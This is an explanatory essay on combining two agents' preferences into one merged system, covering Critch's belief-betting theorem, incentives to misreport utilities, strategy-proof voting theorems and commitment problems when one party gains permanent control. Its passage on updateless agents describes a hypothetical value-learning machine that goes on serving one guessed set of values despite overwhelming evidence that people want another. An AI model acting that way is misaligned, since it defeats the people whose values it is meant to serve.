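Some economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and would require a merged agent to follow the principals' shared preferences only where the principals also agree on the probabilities. Under that rule, the weights stay fixed and the merged agent averages the two sides' beliefs. A robot built this way, with equal weights, would halve the cake, although Alice and Bob would both prefer the other robot before they see the cake.

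In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch explained that he cares about efficiency because parties will build a shared system only if each prefers it to its best alternative. An inefficient plan may needlessly be worse for one party than that alternative. He fears that states that fail to agree will race or fight over AI. Yet he does not think people should simply adopt his formula. He thinks its worst use would be to draw in people who like the agreement because they are wrong about what will happen, and who then lose their say. He wants some balance between fairness and cooperation but has no theorem for it.

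Filan countered that stock markets also reward people for knowing more, and that they seem stable. Critch replied that there have been revolts against them, such as Occupy Wall Street, and that they concentrate resources among those who can afford the best predictions. He would like the parties to share information before they commit. In his paper, Critch suggests that one side might give up some weight in exchange for what the other knows, but he leaves the procedure for later work.

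The theorem also assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs and still does not want to revise its own. Filan objected that this may be irrational. Robert Aumann proved that people who began with the same beliefs and know each other's current opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Critch answered that people don't begin with the same beliefs, because they differ in genes and culture. He added that they seldom know exactly what they disagree about, since longer discussion usually turns up confusion over words. That second answer also counts against his own theorem, which requires both sides to know exactly where they differ.

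### Leaving and lying

After five signals, Ben would like to renegotiate. Critch and Russell touch on this when they say that making the implicit bets explicit might help negotiations succeed, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the machine. Critch lists each side's fallback option as an unsolved problem, but he is concerned with the moment of signing, when an efficient policy may already offer one side less than it could get alone.

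If Ana and Ben could each withdraw 30 units after seeing the signals, the loser would do so unless the machine gave them at least that much, so the two could bet only the 40 units of surplus. The problem is worse if Ana herself divides the pool. Ben would lose the bet when the signals favour Ana, but he couldn't win it when they favour him, because nothing would make Ana hand over nearly everything as she is supposed to.

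Even when everyone keeps to the agreement, it is harsher than ordinary betting. *Complete Class*, an essay that derives Critch's result from general theorems about decision rules, compares it with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on values and bet on beliefs. Under futarchy, people who bet badly lose money but keep an equal vote, whereas under Critch's rule they lose voting weight. The essay defends the rule by arguing that sensible agents would not bet everything away and would want to look after those who did. But Ben's logarithmic utility already makes him fairly cautious, and he still ends up with a tenth of a unit. In the comments, the author grants that someone who gets no cooperation from the system has no reason to cooperate in return. Giving such people some weight however their bets turn out might keep them in the agreement, but it would also reduce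 everyone's incentive to form careful beliefs.

The principals might also lie about their beliefs. Suppose Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely, while Bob reports honestly and the starting weights stay equal. If the cake is red, her weight is five times his and she still gets all of it. If it is green, his weight is only 1.8 times hers, which is too low for the robot to give him the whole cake, so it halves the cake. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real beliefs, up from 27. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get from always sharing. If both tell this lie, the robot always halves the cake and neither gains from betting.

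Critch lists incentive compatibility among the problems he has not solved, noting that players may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone. None of the three papers models either behavior.

### Agents that do not update

One reply is that *updateless* agents would not need shifting weights. Such an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and keeps judging it by its original beliefs, whatever it observes later. Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind. A commenter on *Complete Class* suggested giving these agents no probabilities, only utilities over combined outcomes, each of which describes what happens in every possible world. Any efficient merger of two such agents then behaves as if it maximised a·U + b·V with fixed a and b.

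In the cake example, Alice's utility would then apply to pairs of results, one for a red cake and one for a green cake, with the red result counting nine times as much. With equal fixed weights, the robot would still give Alice the red cake and Bob the green one, so the reply describes the same bet in other terms. It could change what happens afterward, because an updateless Bob who sees a red cake still judges the policy as a whole and so would not want to renegotiate it.

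It's unclear whether this would work for two separate agents. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that updateless agents with different beliefs may settle on very different policies and fail to coordinate. They have to decide in advance how much their actions should depend on later information, and no single rule for this is right for all beliefs.

*Geometric UDT* also raises a problem for a single machine that has to learn what people value. The machine assigns equal probability to people valuing puppies and people valuing rainbows. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each set of values concerns only the world in which people hold it, the best policy is to find out which they value and act on it, which averages 95. But suppose each set of values counts what the machine would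 have done in the other world equally. Always making rainbows then averages 100, while finding out still averages 95. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows forever, even with overwhelming evidence that people want puppies.

The essay proposes Nash bargaining between the two sets of values, with the policy of an ordinary updating machine as the disagreement point. This keeps the machine from ignoring either set completely. But the rule can't improve on that policy if one set of values is the exact opposite of another, because the two can never both gain. A commenter doubted that the example needs a remedy, because if neither set of values depends on which world is real, the machine may as well make whatever takes fewer resources. The author replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if people turned out to value puppies, and they did not reach agreement.

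## Whether the agents will report their utilities truthfully

A merged agent can only combine the utility functions it receives, and each side supplies its own. We can suppose for now that a trustworthy machine will apply whatever rule Ana and Ben agree on. Their agreement will then be honoured, and the only doubt is whether they will report their utilities truthfully.

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide one unit of grain, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana's utility equals her share, 1 − y, and Ben's is the square root of his share, y. Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains, (1 − y)·√y, which gives Ben 1/3. If Ben claims that his utility also equals his share, the rule maximises (1 − y)·y and gives him 1/2. This raises his true utility from about 0.58 to 0.71.

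Ben prefers more grain under both his true and reported utility functions, so he has lied only about his attitude to risk. He is actually *risk-averse*, and values a quarter of the grain for certain as much as an even chance of all or nothing. When the agents get nothing if they fail to agree, Nash's rule gives less to a risk-averse agent, so Ben gains by hiding his risk aversion.

### How far the lying goes

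Economists call this a distortion game. The agents report utility functions, a bargaining rule picks an outcome from the reports, and each agent judges that outcome by its true utility. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) reviews what was known about such games. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied the division of a single good under Nash's rule, where agents may claim any degree of risk aversion but may not claim to enjoy risk. Each agent then does best to claim linear utility, whatever the other reports, and they split the good equally. Only the more cautious agent gains from this, because an agent whose utility is already linear cannot gain by lying. The lie wastes no grain and only moves some from Ana to Ben.

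Gómez argued that a liar need not stop at claiming linear utility. Suppose Ben truthfully reports his square-root utility and Ana claims a utility of 1 − √(1 − x) for a share of x, as if each additional bit were worth more to her than the last. Ben's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Ana cannot push it any lower, because Nash's rule always gives an agent at least half of the utility it reports for getting everything, and a quarter of the grain gives Ben exactly half the utility he would get from all of it. The economist Joel Sobel first saw how this property protects honest agents.

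Once agents can claim to enjoy risk, there is no longer a single best lie. In the grain example, any division that gives Ben between 1/4 and 1/2 can result from a pair of reports that neither agent would want to change alone. An agent that can commit to a report first can choose its preferred end of that range. If both exaggerate too much, then under their reported utilities no division improves on tossing a coin for the whole unit, and Gómez assumes they then toss the coin.

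In these games everyone knows that both agents want more grain and that disagreement leaves them with nothing. Armstrong drops these assumptions in *Lying in negotiations*. Given one agent's utility function, he calls an outcome admissible if the bargaining rule would select it for some utility function the other agent might have. A liar who knows his honest partner's utility function can pick his favourite admissible outcome and claim the utility function that leads to it. This works for any rule that depends only on the two utility functions and the disagreement point. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, the admissible outcomes are all those that both agents prefer to no deal.

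That range is much wider than in Gómez's games, because Armstrong's liar can also misstate how much he values the disagreement outcome. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben divide a pool of 100 units, and each would have 30 without a deal. Ben could claim that he would rather keep his 30 than accept anything below 69 from the pool. Any rule that respects the disagreement point must then give him at least 69, which is nearly the whole surplus on top of his 30.

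Armstrong's own mutual worth rule is even easier to exploit. It gives a unit more weight when it goes to the agent that would gain less from controlling the other. Suppose Ben has unlimited storage but claims to have room for only 99 units. He would then seem to gain 69 units from controlling Ana, while she would gain 70 from controlling him. Each unit therefore counts slightly more when it goes to Ben, and the rule gives him 99 of the 100. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, he would do better to overstate his storage. If he had room for only 54 units, he could raise his share from 45 to 50 by claiming room for all 100.

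Armstrong suggests several remedies. Agents could investigate what their partner really values, for instance by inspecting its code, or they could hide their own utility functions. They could also deal with many partners at once, so that no single lie works against all of them. Finally, they could use only rules that are hard to exploit, which he calls "the counsel of despair" because he expects such rules to give up most of the gains from trade. A commenter replied that sellers use such rules all the time when they set a price without asking what the buyer wants.

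### The theorems of Gibbard and Hylland

An agent who could get many different outcomes by lying has no reason to lie if honesty already gives him the one he likes best. Armstrong points out that random dictatorship meets this condition, and he conjectures that only random dictatorship and its variants do. Two much older theorems bear on his conjecture.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers voters who rank a finite set of alternatives without ties. A *decision scheme* turns their rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. It is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever raise its expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit and whatever utilities lie behind its true ranking. Gibbard proved that a scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it is a probability mixture of schemes that each meet three conditions:

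- The scheme is either *unilateral*, meaning that only one voter's ranking affects the result, or *duple*, meaning that only two fixed alternatives can ever win.
- If a voter reorders some alternatives at the top of its ranking among themselves, or reorders those below them, the total probability of the top group stays the same.
- Moving an alternative up in a ranking never lowers its probability.

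Two corollaries apply when there are at least three alternatives. If a strategy-proof scheme never selects an alternative when there is another that every voter prefers, it must be a random dictatorship, though voters may have unequal chances of being the dictator. If the scheme also never produces a lottery when there is another that every voter prefers, the same voter must always be the dictator.

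Gibbard's voters submit only rankings, whereas a merged agent would also want to know how strong each agent's preferences are. The economist Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that this information does not help. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The result again requires at least three alternatives. Each agent may report any utility function that has a single favourite and is scaled to run from 0 to 1. If all the agents have the same favourite, the scheme must choose it. Under these conditions, a scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship in which each agent's chance of becoming dictator is fixed in advance.

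Armstrong's conjecture is right if agents might have any preferences and the rule must choose their favourite whenever they share one. Without that second requirement it is false, as Gibbard shows with a scheme that draws two alternatives at random and lets the voters decide between them by majority. With two voters, a coin toss can settle any disagreement. Lying can only hurt a voter under this scheme, although neither voter is ever a dictator. But the scheme may ignore a shared favourite. If Ana and Ben both like A best out of three alternatives, the draw leaves A out a third of the time. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) describes a problem where such votes between pairs are still the best strategy-proof method, because the aim is to avoid what voters like least.

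The other requirement, that any preferences are possible, matters just as much. If everyone knows that Ana and Ben each want only more grain, they can agree on 50 units each without reporting anything. They then have nothing to lie about and still get the full surplus, so Armstrong's claim that honesty requires giving up most of the gains from trade doesn't hold in this case. But a fixed split can't respond to anything the agents know privately.

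Other exceptions to the theorems are less useful to two agents. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, find attractive strategy-proof schemes if some alternative always beats every other in a majority vote. But two voters form a majority only when they agree, so Ana and Ben would already need to have the same favourite. Dutta and colleagues look at agents whose utilities for different alternatives are either equal or differ by some minimum amount. Their example of a strategy-proof scheme for two agents and three alternatives can choose an alternative that is neither agent's favourite. But that alternative's probability is at most 1/9 if the minimum difference is an eighth of the scale, and it shrinks to zero as the minimum does.

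### What random dictatorship costs

Suppose Ana ranks three plans A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, B, A. Each assigns a utility of 1 to their favourite, 0.9 to B and 0 to their least favourite. A random dictatorship with equal chances never chooses B, so each can expect 0.5. Both would much prefer getting B for certain. Gibbard's random pairs would do better here, because B would win a third of the time and each agent could expect 0.63. Dutta and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a thousand voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never chooses.

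How much the agents lose under random dictatorship depends on how much they dislike risk. If their utilities are linear, Ana and Ben lose nothing on average by tossing a coin for the pool of 100 units. If their utilities are the square roots of their shares, the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, while an equal split gives each about 7.1. Random dictatorship makes it safe to report honestly by giving all the power to one agent chosen by lot, but many agents would merge precisely to avoid being ruled by the other.

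Requiring the other agent's consent limits the dictator's power but does not always make the lottery efficient. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* describes a seller whose object is worth nothing to her and $10 to a buyer. A coin toss decides who names the price, and the other may refuse. If the seller wins, she asks for $10, and if the buyer wins, he offers $0, so each gains $5 on average. With a 60% tax on whatever the seller earns above $5, she keeps only $7 of the $10, so her average falls to $3.50 while the buyer's stays at $5. Trading at $5 would avoid the tax and give them $5 each.

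### When neither knows the other's utility

Gibbard and Hylland require a rule to make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the other agent reports. In Bayesian mechanism design, each agent knows its own utility function but only the probabilities of the other's, and honesty only has to be best on average when the other agent is honest too. Armstrong had left this case open, saying it was unclear how far a liar could exploit a partner whose utility he did not know.

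Much of this work relies on the revelation principle, which van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, credit to a 1979 paper by Myerson. Suppose Ana and Ben would haggle in some way, each using a strategy that suits their own utility function. A mediator could instead ask for both functions and play those strategies for them. Lying would only make the mediator play a strategy suited to a different utility function, so neither would gain by it. So if no plan based on honest reports can achieve some result, no form of haggling can achieve it either.

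In Myerson's earlier example, a seller claimed that a worthless object was worth $80 to him, and perhaps a better pricing rule would have kept him honest. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that there is often no rule good enough. One trader owns an object and the other may buy it. Their values for it are private and independent, and each comes from a known distribution with positive density throughout some range. If the two ranges overlap, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

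- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- Each trader does best on average by being honest.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

One way to encourage a buyer and seller to be honest is to charge the buyer only what the seller claims the object is worth, and to pay the seller what the buyer claims it is worth. Neither can then improve their own price by lying. But if the seller values the object at $30 and the buyer values it at $70, the buyer pays $30 and the seller receives $70, so someone else has to provide the other $40.

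*Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that efficient bargaining can depend on who owns what at the start. If both agents own part of the resource and have equal bargaining power, efficient bargaining is often possible even when the ranges of their possible values overlap. A part-owner may end up either buying or selling, so it has less reason to push its reported value in one direction. If the ranges are far enough apart, bargaining is efficient regardless of who owns the resource or has the bargaining power. This applies to Ana and Ben's grain, since both know that using it jointly adds 40 units.

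The agents may still disagree about what each would lose if the deal failed. In an example from Van Damme and Lang, two players must decide who gets a dollar they cannot split, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. When the players know each other's attitudes to risk, the standard bargaining rules give the more cautious player a better chance of the dollar, because a certain 25 cents is worth more to that player. When those attitudes are private, both players would claim to be cautious. Van Damme and Lang prove that an efficient rule must then ignore these claims. If the rule treats the players alike, it must give each an even chance of the dollar, provided both are known to prefer this to disagreement.

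The theorem assumes that disagreement is never efficient, that the efficient frontier is a straight line and that every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. It still holds for frontiers that are not straight if the two players' payoffs are independent or one of them has at most two possible values. It rules out the lie that helped Ben so much against Armstrong's honest partner, but an agent that truly has a good alternative gets no credit for it. A rule that responds to these claims, such as the version of Nash's solution that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed for private information, must let some worthwhile deals fail.

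### How much compromise survives

*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) studies the problem of plans A, B and C. Two agents rank the plans in opposite orders, and both know this. Each assigns a utility of 1 to its favourite plan and 0 to its least favourite. Each agent's utility for B, t₁ or t₂, is known only to that agent, and the two values are independent. With equal weights, the efficient rule chooses B whenever t₁ + t₂ is above 1. Otherwise it can choose either A or C, since both give a total of 1.

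Suppose a merged agent followed this rule and tossed a coin between A and C whenever it rejected B. Agents would exaggerate in both directions. If the other agent is honest and its value for B is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent that prefers B to the coin toss does best to report a value of 1, and an agent that prefers the toss does best to report 0. To keep agents honest, the rule must reduce an agent's chance of getting its favourite when its report makes B more likely.

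Börgers and Postl calculate that when the rule rejects B, it would need to choose the first agent's favourite with probability 1 − t₂ and the second's with probability 1 − t₁. If t₁ is 0.3 and t₂ is 0.4, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. They add up to 1.3, but probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, just as the traders could not pay out more money than they had. Every efficient rule that rewards honesty would need the same probabilities on average, so no such rule exists.

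The obstacle is simpler when the weights are unequal. The efficient rule never chooses the favourite of the agent with the lower weight, because the other agent's favourite always has a higher weighted total. That agent has nothing to give up in return for B, so it would always claim that B was worth 1 to it, since the alternative is the plan it likes least.

The loss turns out to be tiny if the agents settle for the best rule that does reward honesty. With equal weights and all values equally likely, Börgers and Postl estimate it at 0.015% of total utility. The rule they find is almost the same as the efficient one, except that it gives up on B if either agent values it at less than about 0.08. They repeated the calculation for a hundred other distributions, and the loss was always below 0.025%. These are numerical results for a grid of 80 possible values per agent, not a general proof,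 and they assume that both agents know the distribution. Here is how the rules compare when all values are equally likely:

| Rule | When honesty pays | Total utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient compromise | Not always | None |
| Best rule if neither agent can refuse | On average | 0.015% |
| Best rule if either agent can insist on a coin toss between the favourites | On average | 2.23% |
| Random dictatorship | Always | 14.3% |

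Much of the value lost under random dictatorship is therefore due to the requirement that neither agent can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. The table also shows that a right to refuse increases the loss by a factor of about 150, though it remains small here.

### Linking many decisions

An agent can gain influence over a one-off decision by giving up some of its chance of getting its favourite option. If the agents decide together repeatedly, an agent can instead give up influence over later decisions.

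Suppose Ana and Ben must choose every week between her plan and his. Getting their own way is worth 3 to each of them in half of the weeks and 1 in the others, and each knows only their own value that week. If they were honest, they could choose the plan of whoever cared more, tossing a coin for ties, and each would average 1.25 a week. If they treated each week separately, however, both would always claim to care a lot, so they would toss a coin every time and average 1.

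Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed in 2007 to limit how often an agent can make each claim. Over 100 weeks, Ana and Ben could each say 50 times that they care a lot. Ben does best to save these claims for the weeks that matter most to him, because a claim he uses on one week isn't available for another. Chance still causes some errors. If 55 of the weeks matter a lot to Ben, he has to understate his interest in five of them. The share of such errors falls as the number of decisions grows, and if the agents are patient enough, the result comes close to full efficiency.

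This works only if the agents have to stay. If Ben uses most of his claims early, Ana will usually win for many weeks afterward, and he would like to leave. Caro Burnett and Carrasco, in *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, study two agents who repeatedly choose a joint action, cannot pay each other and can leave at any time. Each agent would rather leave than let the other decide everything. Caro Burnett and Carrasco prove that the agents' total payoff then stays below the efficient level by at least some fixed amount, however close the discount factor is to 1. An efficient arrangement must sometimes let an agent get its way now in exchange for nearly all its future influence. An agent that can leave cannot credibly promise this, because it would leave once it had to let the other agent decide.

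The right to leave also determines who has power in the long run. If neither agent can leave, the best mechanism eventually makes one of them a dictator, because they repeatedly trade influence until one holds all of it. If both can leave, influence keeps shifting between them forever. If only one can leave, that agent's influence grows on average until the agent makes every decision.

### When Ana is in control

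Without the trustworthy machine, Ana holds the pool and applies the rule herself. She knows her own utility function and doesn't have to report it, so the reporting constraint applies only to Ben. If Ana applies the rule as though she needed more grain than she does, she breaks the agreement, though Ben may be unable to tell.

Even bargaining power, which is milder than decisive power, makes it easy to secure the weaker side's honesty. In Loertscher and Marx's model, an agent with all the bargaining power makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the seller has this power and both traders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who values the object at 0 asks for 1/2, and one who values it at 0.6 asks for 0.8. The buyer can only accept or refuse, and has no reason to refuse when the object is worth the price. But the seller's high prices put off some buyers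 who value the object more than she does, so on average the two get only three quarters of the possible gains from trade.

Even this seller may need the buyer to believe her. In another of Salamanca's examples, only the seller knows whether her object is of high or low quality. A high-quality object is worth $5 to her and $10 to the buyer, while a low-quality one is worth $0 to her and $5 to the buyer. The buyer thinks the chance of high quality is 2/5, so on average he would value the object at $7. But a seller with a high-quality object would rather ask for $10, and accept an even chance of no sale as proof that she isn't bluffing, than ask for $7. The buyer can therefore infer that a seller who asks for $7 has a low-quality object, and he refuses.

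Once Ana has decisive power, she doesn't need Ben's belief or consent. If she carries out her favourite outcome, she is a dictator in Gibbard's sense, and the reporting constraint holds because Ben cannot gain by lying when nothing he says affects the result. If she means to serve the combined objective, his report can affect the result, so he again has reasons to distort it. He could hide his caution, as in the division of a single unit, or exaggerate what he gave up by handing over his grain. Ana would have to decide how far to believe him, and Ben has a reason to tell her anything, true or false, only if he expects her to act on it.

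## Whether the agent in control will keep its promise

Suppose now that Ana and Ben know each other's utility functions, so neither can misreport them. They agree that Ben will hand over all 30 of his units and that Ana will give him 50 from the resulting pool of 100. She might still not give him the 50 once she controls the pool.

If they meet only once, she won't keep her promise. By the time she has to give Ben anything, his grain is already in her store. Giving him p units leaves her with 100 − p, and giving him nothing leaves her with 100. Ben can work out in advance that if he gives her t units, he will end up with 30 − t, so he gives her none. They both finish with 30, and the 40 units of surplus are lost.

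Ana loses as much from this as Ben does. She would have had 50 units if she had been unable to cheat. Talking beforehand doesn't help her, because she would promise to hand over 50 units whether or not she meant it.

### Meeting again

Ana and Ben each receive 30 new units every period, so Ben can punish her for breaking her promise. Suppose he hands over everything each period as long as Ana has always kept her promise, and nothing from then on once she has broken it. After a breach, they each get 30 per period.

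An income of x in every period, starting now, is worth x/(1 − δ) today. If Ana always pays, she gets 100 − p per period. If she breaks her promise, she gets 100 once and 30 from then on. She therefore honours the agreement only if

(100 − p)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 30δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 100 − p ≥ 100 − 70δ, or

p ≤ 70δ.

Ben won't hand over 30 units for less than 30 in return. So a full transfer is possible only if 70δ is at least 30, which means δ must be at least 3/7 (about 0.43). An equal split, with a payment of 50, requires a δ of at least 5/7 (about 0.71). At δ = 0.9, Ana would honour payments of up to 63.

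With an equal split, Ana gains 50 units now by breaking her promise but loses 20 in every later period. At δ = 0.8, those later losses are worth 80 today, so she keeps her promise. But suppose one harvest is so good that she owes 100 units for that period, while she expects later periods to be normal. She would then keep the 100, since it exceeds the 80 she would lose. Ana may therefore break her promise after an exceptional harvest even if she keeps it in ordinary years, because she gains more from a breach when she owes more.

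The argument also assumes an open-ended future. If both know which period is the last, Ana will keep everything in that period, so Ben will hand over nothing. She then has no reason to share in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end weakens the argument less. If there is a 20% chance after each period that they never meet again, Ana behaves as though her δ were a fifth lower.

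After a breach, both Ana and Ben would gain by forgetting it and starting again, so Ben's threat won't deter Ana if she expects him to forgive her. Ben could instead require her to hand him her own 30 units in each of the next two periods, while he hands over nothing, before they return to the equal split. At δ = 0.8, this penalty is just harsh enough to deter a breach and just mild enough that she would go through with it. Ben would have 60 units in each of those two periods instead of his usual 50, so he has no reason to return to the equal split early.

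Even with patient agents, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If Ben expects Ana to keep everything whatever happens, he hands over nothing, so she never gets a chance to prove him wrong.

### Lent power and permanent power

So far Ben has handed over one harvest at a time. Ana controls the pool until the end of the period, and then Ben decides again. Suppose he instead signs over the field that grows his grain. Ana now receives the full 100 units every period, whether or not she pays him.

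Ana's income is worth (100 − p)/(1 − δ) if she pays and 100/(1 − δ) if she doesn't, so she won't keep a promise to pay anything above zero at any δ below 1. Greater patience doesn't help, because it also makes her care more about the payments she would have to make later.

The two cases differ only in what Ana gets after a breach. Call this amount B per period. The same calculation as before then gives

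p ≤ δ(100 − B).

| Ana's income per period after a breach (B) | Largest payment she honours | The same at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ at which Ben would hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70δ | 63 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 50δ | 45 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 30δ | 27 | none below 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | none below 1 |

The middle rows could describe cases where Ana has learned to do some of the joint work without Ben, or has kept some of his tools. The agreement can fail even if she lacks complete control, because once she can count on 70 units without his cooperation, she will not honour any payment he would accept.

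Whether Ana keeps her promise depends mainly on whether Ben lends her his power or gives it up permanently. If he lends it, she will still need him next period, so she will keep her promise if she is patient enough. Once he gives it up permanently, she needs nothing more from him and no longer has that reason to keep it. If Ben foresees this, he will keep his field, and an agent who sees another about to gain permanent power may even fight to prevent it.

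Myerson's ruler faced an inequality of the same form, where the income after he broke his promise was what his country could produce without outside capital.

Ertürk (2010), in *Asymmetric Power and the Commitment Problem of the Powerful*, argues that punishing a breach requires a rough balance of power, and that the strong party suffers too when the weak party cannot retaliate. He takes an example from the economic historian Avner Greif, in which a medieval ruler wants foreign merchants to trade in his territory. Once they do, he is tempted to rob them one at a time. The merchants can prevent this by threatening a joint boycott.

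Suppose 50 merchants each pay the ruler 1 unit in duties per period, and one merchant's cargo is worth 10. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, one merchant's future duties, starting next period, are worth 4 units today, so the ruler will take the cargo if he expects only its owner to leave. If he expects all 50 to leave, he would lose 200, so he will not take it. The threat also benefits the ruler, because without it the merchants might never have come.

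According to Ertürk, kinship and shared ideas of fairness can give weak parties similar protection in traditional communities, while trade between strangers offers less. But all these remedies depend on the strong party still wanting something the weak can withhold. The merchants could not have restrained a ruler who already owned their ships and could sail them himself.

### Why politics may lack a Coase theorem

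The economist Ronald Coase argued that people with clear property rights and no transaction costs will reach an efficient result by bargaining, whoever holds the rights at the start. The political Coase theorem applies the same reasoning to rulers. It predicts that they will prefer efficient policies because these leave more for them to take.

Some economists have defended versions of this view. Gary Becker argued that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies, because the losers from a wasteful policy have more to gain by fighting it. Donald Wittman argued that democracies with rational voters generally produce efficient outcomes.

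Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, replies that the theorem relies on enforceable contracts. The state enforces most contracts, but nobody can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. He describes a double commitment problem:

- Rulers who keep their power cannot commit themselves not to use it.
- If they give it up in return for future payments, the citizens cannot commit themselves to pay, because the former rulers can no longer make them.

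Ana faces the second half of this problem if she already owns Ben's field and he offers to pay her to return it. Once he has it back, he has no more reason to pay than she had, so an agent in her position can be stuck with power it would gladly sell. Ertürk recalls a similar case from the economist Thomas Schelling, about a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but doesn't dare to. The victim sincerely wants to promise not to go to the police, but will have no reason to keep that promise once free.

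Acemoglu also tries to show that societies do choose inefficient policies. In 1950, North and South Korea had about the same income per person, $770 at constant international prices. By the late 1990s, according to estimates he cites, it was $1,183 in the North and $12,152 in the South. He grants that the two governments may at first have disagreed about which policies would work. But by the 1980s or 1990s, the North's leaders could see that their policies had failed, and he concludes that they kept them to protect their own position.

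His other main example is European colonisation. Europeans tended to set up governments designed to extract resources where malaria and yellow fever killed many settlers, and institutions that protected settlers' property where large numbers survived. Beliefs are an unlikely explanation, since British colonists set up both kinds. Acemoglu and two co-authors used this variation to estimate that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could increase its income up to sevenfold in the long run.

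This evidence counts against the political Coase theorem as a description of the world, but it doesn't show why the theorem fails. A colonial government might extract resources wastefully because it is short-sighted or badly informed. Acemoglu grants that commitment problems are not the only obstacle to efficient policies, and his case that they are the main one rests mostly on theory.

### A ruler and his citizens

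In Acemoglu's model, a ruler faces many identical citizens. In each period, the citizens first decide how much effort to invest, and the ruler then decides how much of their output to take. Citizens can also switch to hidden production, which yields less but which the ruler cannot tax.

In a single period the ruler takes everything, so the citizens hide. The result would be efficient if the ruler could commit to a tax in advance, or if the citizens could commit to paying him after he gave up power. Bargaining power would then affect only how they divided the gain, as the political Coase theorem predicts.

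Without commitment, they have to rely on repetition. Let y be the citizens' taxable output and R the income from natural resources, which the ruler can take whatever the citizens do. If he seizes everything, the citizens hide from then on and he is left with R per period. He will therefore be content with a tax T only if

T ≥ (1 − δ)·y + R.

The honouring constraint applies here too. The more the citizens produce, the more tax the ruler must receive to keep him from seizing everything. But the citizens will pay only if they do at least as well as they would in hiding. As they produce more, their effort becomes more burdensome relative to what it adds, so beyond some level of output the tax he would require would leave them worse off than hiding.

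Suppose effort e produces √e and costs the citizen e/2, hidden production is worth 0.08 to each citizen, and there are no natural resources. The efficient effort is 1, which produces an output of 1 and a net gain of 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the ruler would need a tax of at least 0.5 to refrain from seizing that output, but the citizens would pay no more than 0.42. The table gives the ruler's and citizens' gains per citizen in the main cases.

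| Arrangement at δ = 0.5 | Taxable output | Ruler | Citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens hide | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best credible deal for the citizens | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Best credible deal for the ruler | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Efficient deal on the ruler's best terms, if he could commit | 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

In the middle rows, when the citizens have all the bargaining power, they choose a lower output than the ruler would. Each increase in output raises the tax they must pay to ensure that he keeps his promise, and they bear the whole burden of the extra effort. Bargaining power therefore affects the size of the surplus as well as its division, so the political Coase theorem fails in a second way.

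Acemoglu then drops the assumption that citizens choose their effort together. Suppose the ruler charges each citizen a fixed tax of 0.40 and everyone is supposed to produce 0.8. Each citizen keeps anything produced beyond the tax, and one citizen's effort has no noticeable effect on the total, so they all raise their effort to 1. Output rises to 1, but the ruler's current and future taxes are together worth only 0.40/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80, so he seizes everything and the arrangement collapses.

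A *distortionary tax*, one that changes how much people choose to produce, can prevent this. If the ruler takes 20% of each citizen's output plus a fixed sum of 0.24, citizens lower their effort to 0.64 and produce 0.8. The tax still comes to 0.40, which is now just enough for the ruler to keep the agreement. The lower output leaves the ruler with less to gain by breaking it. With only a fixed charge, the ruler would break the agreement, though economists usually consider distortionary taxes more wasteful. Acemoglu presents this as an implication of his model and says it isn't clear how much it matters in practice.

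In the model, a ruler's insecurity can also have opposite effects, depending on what causes it. If the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power each period whatever he does, he cares less about future taxes, and the highest credible output falls from 0.8 to about 0.66. With enforceable contracts, the same risk would not affect output.

But suppose the citizens can try to remove a ruler who has seized their output without losing much themselves, and a removed ruler loses what he took. In the example, a 16% chance of success is enough to make the efficient output credible. This agrees with Myerson's finding that a ruler can gain by making himself easier to overthrow. For Ana, the chance of losing the pool would likewise have to depend on whether she had paid. If she might lose it even after paying, she has more reason to take everything while she can.

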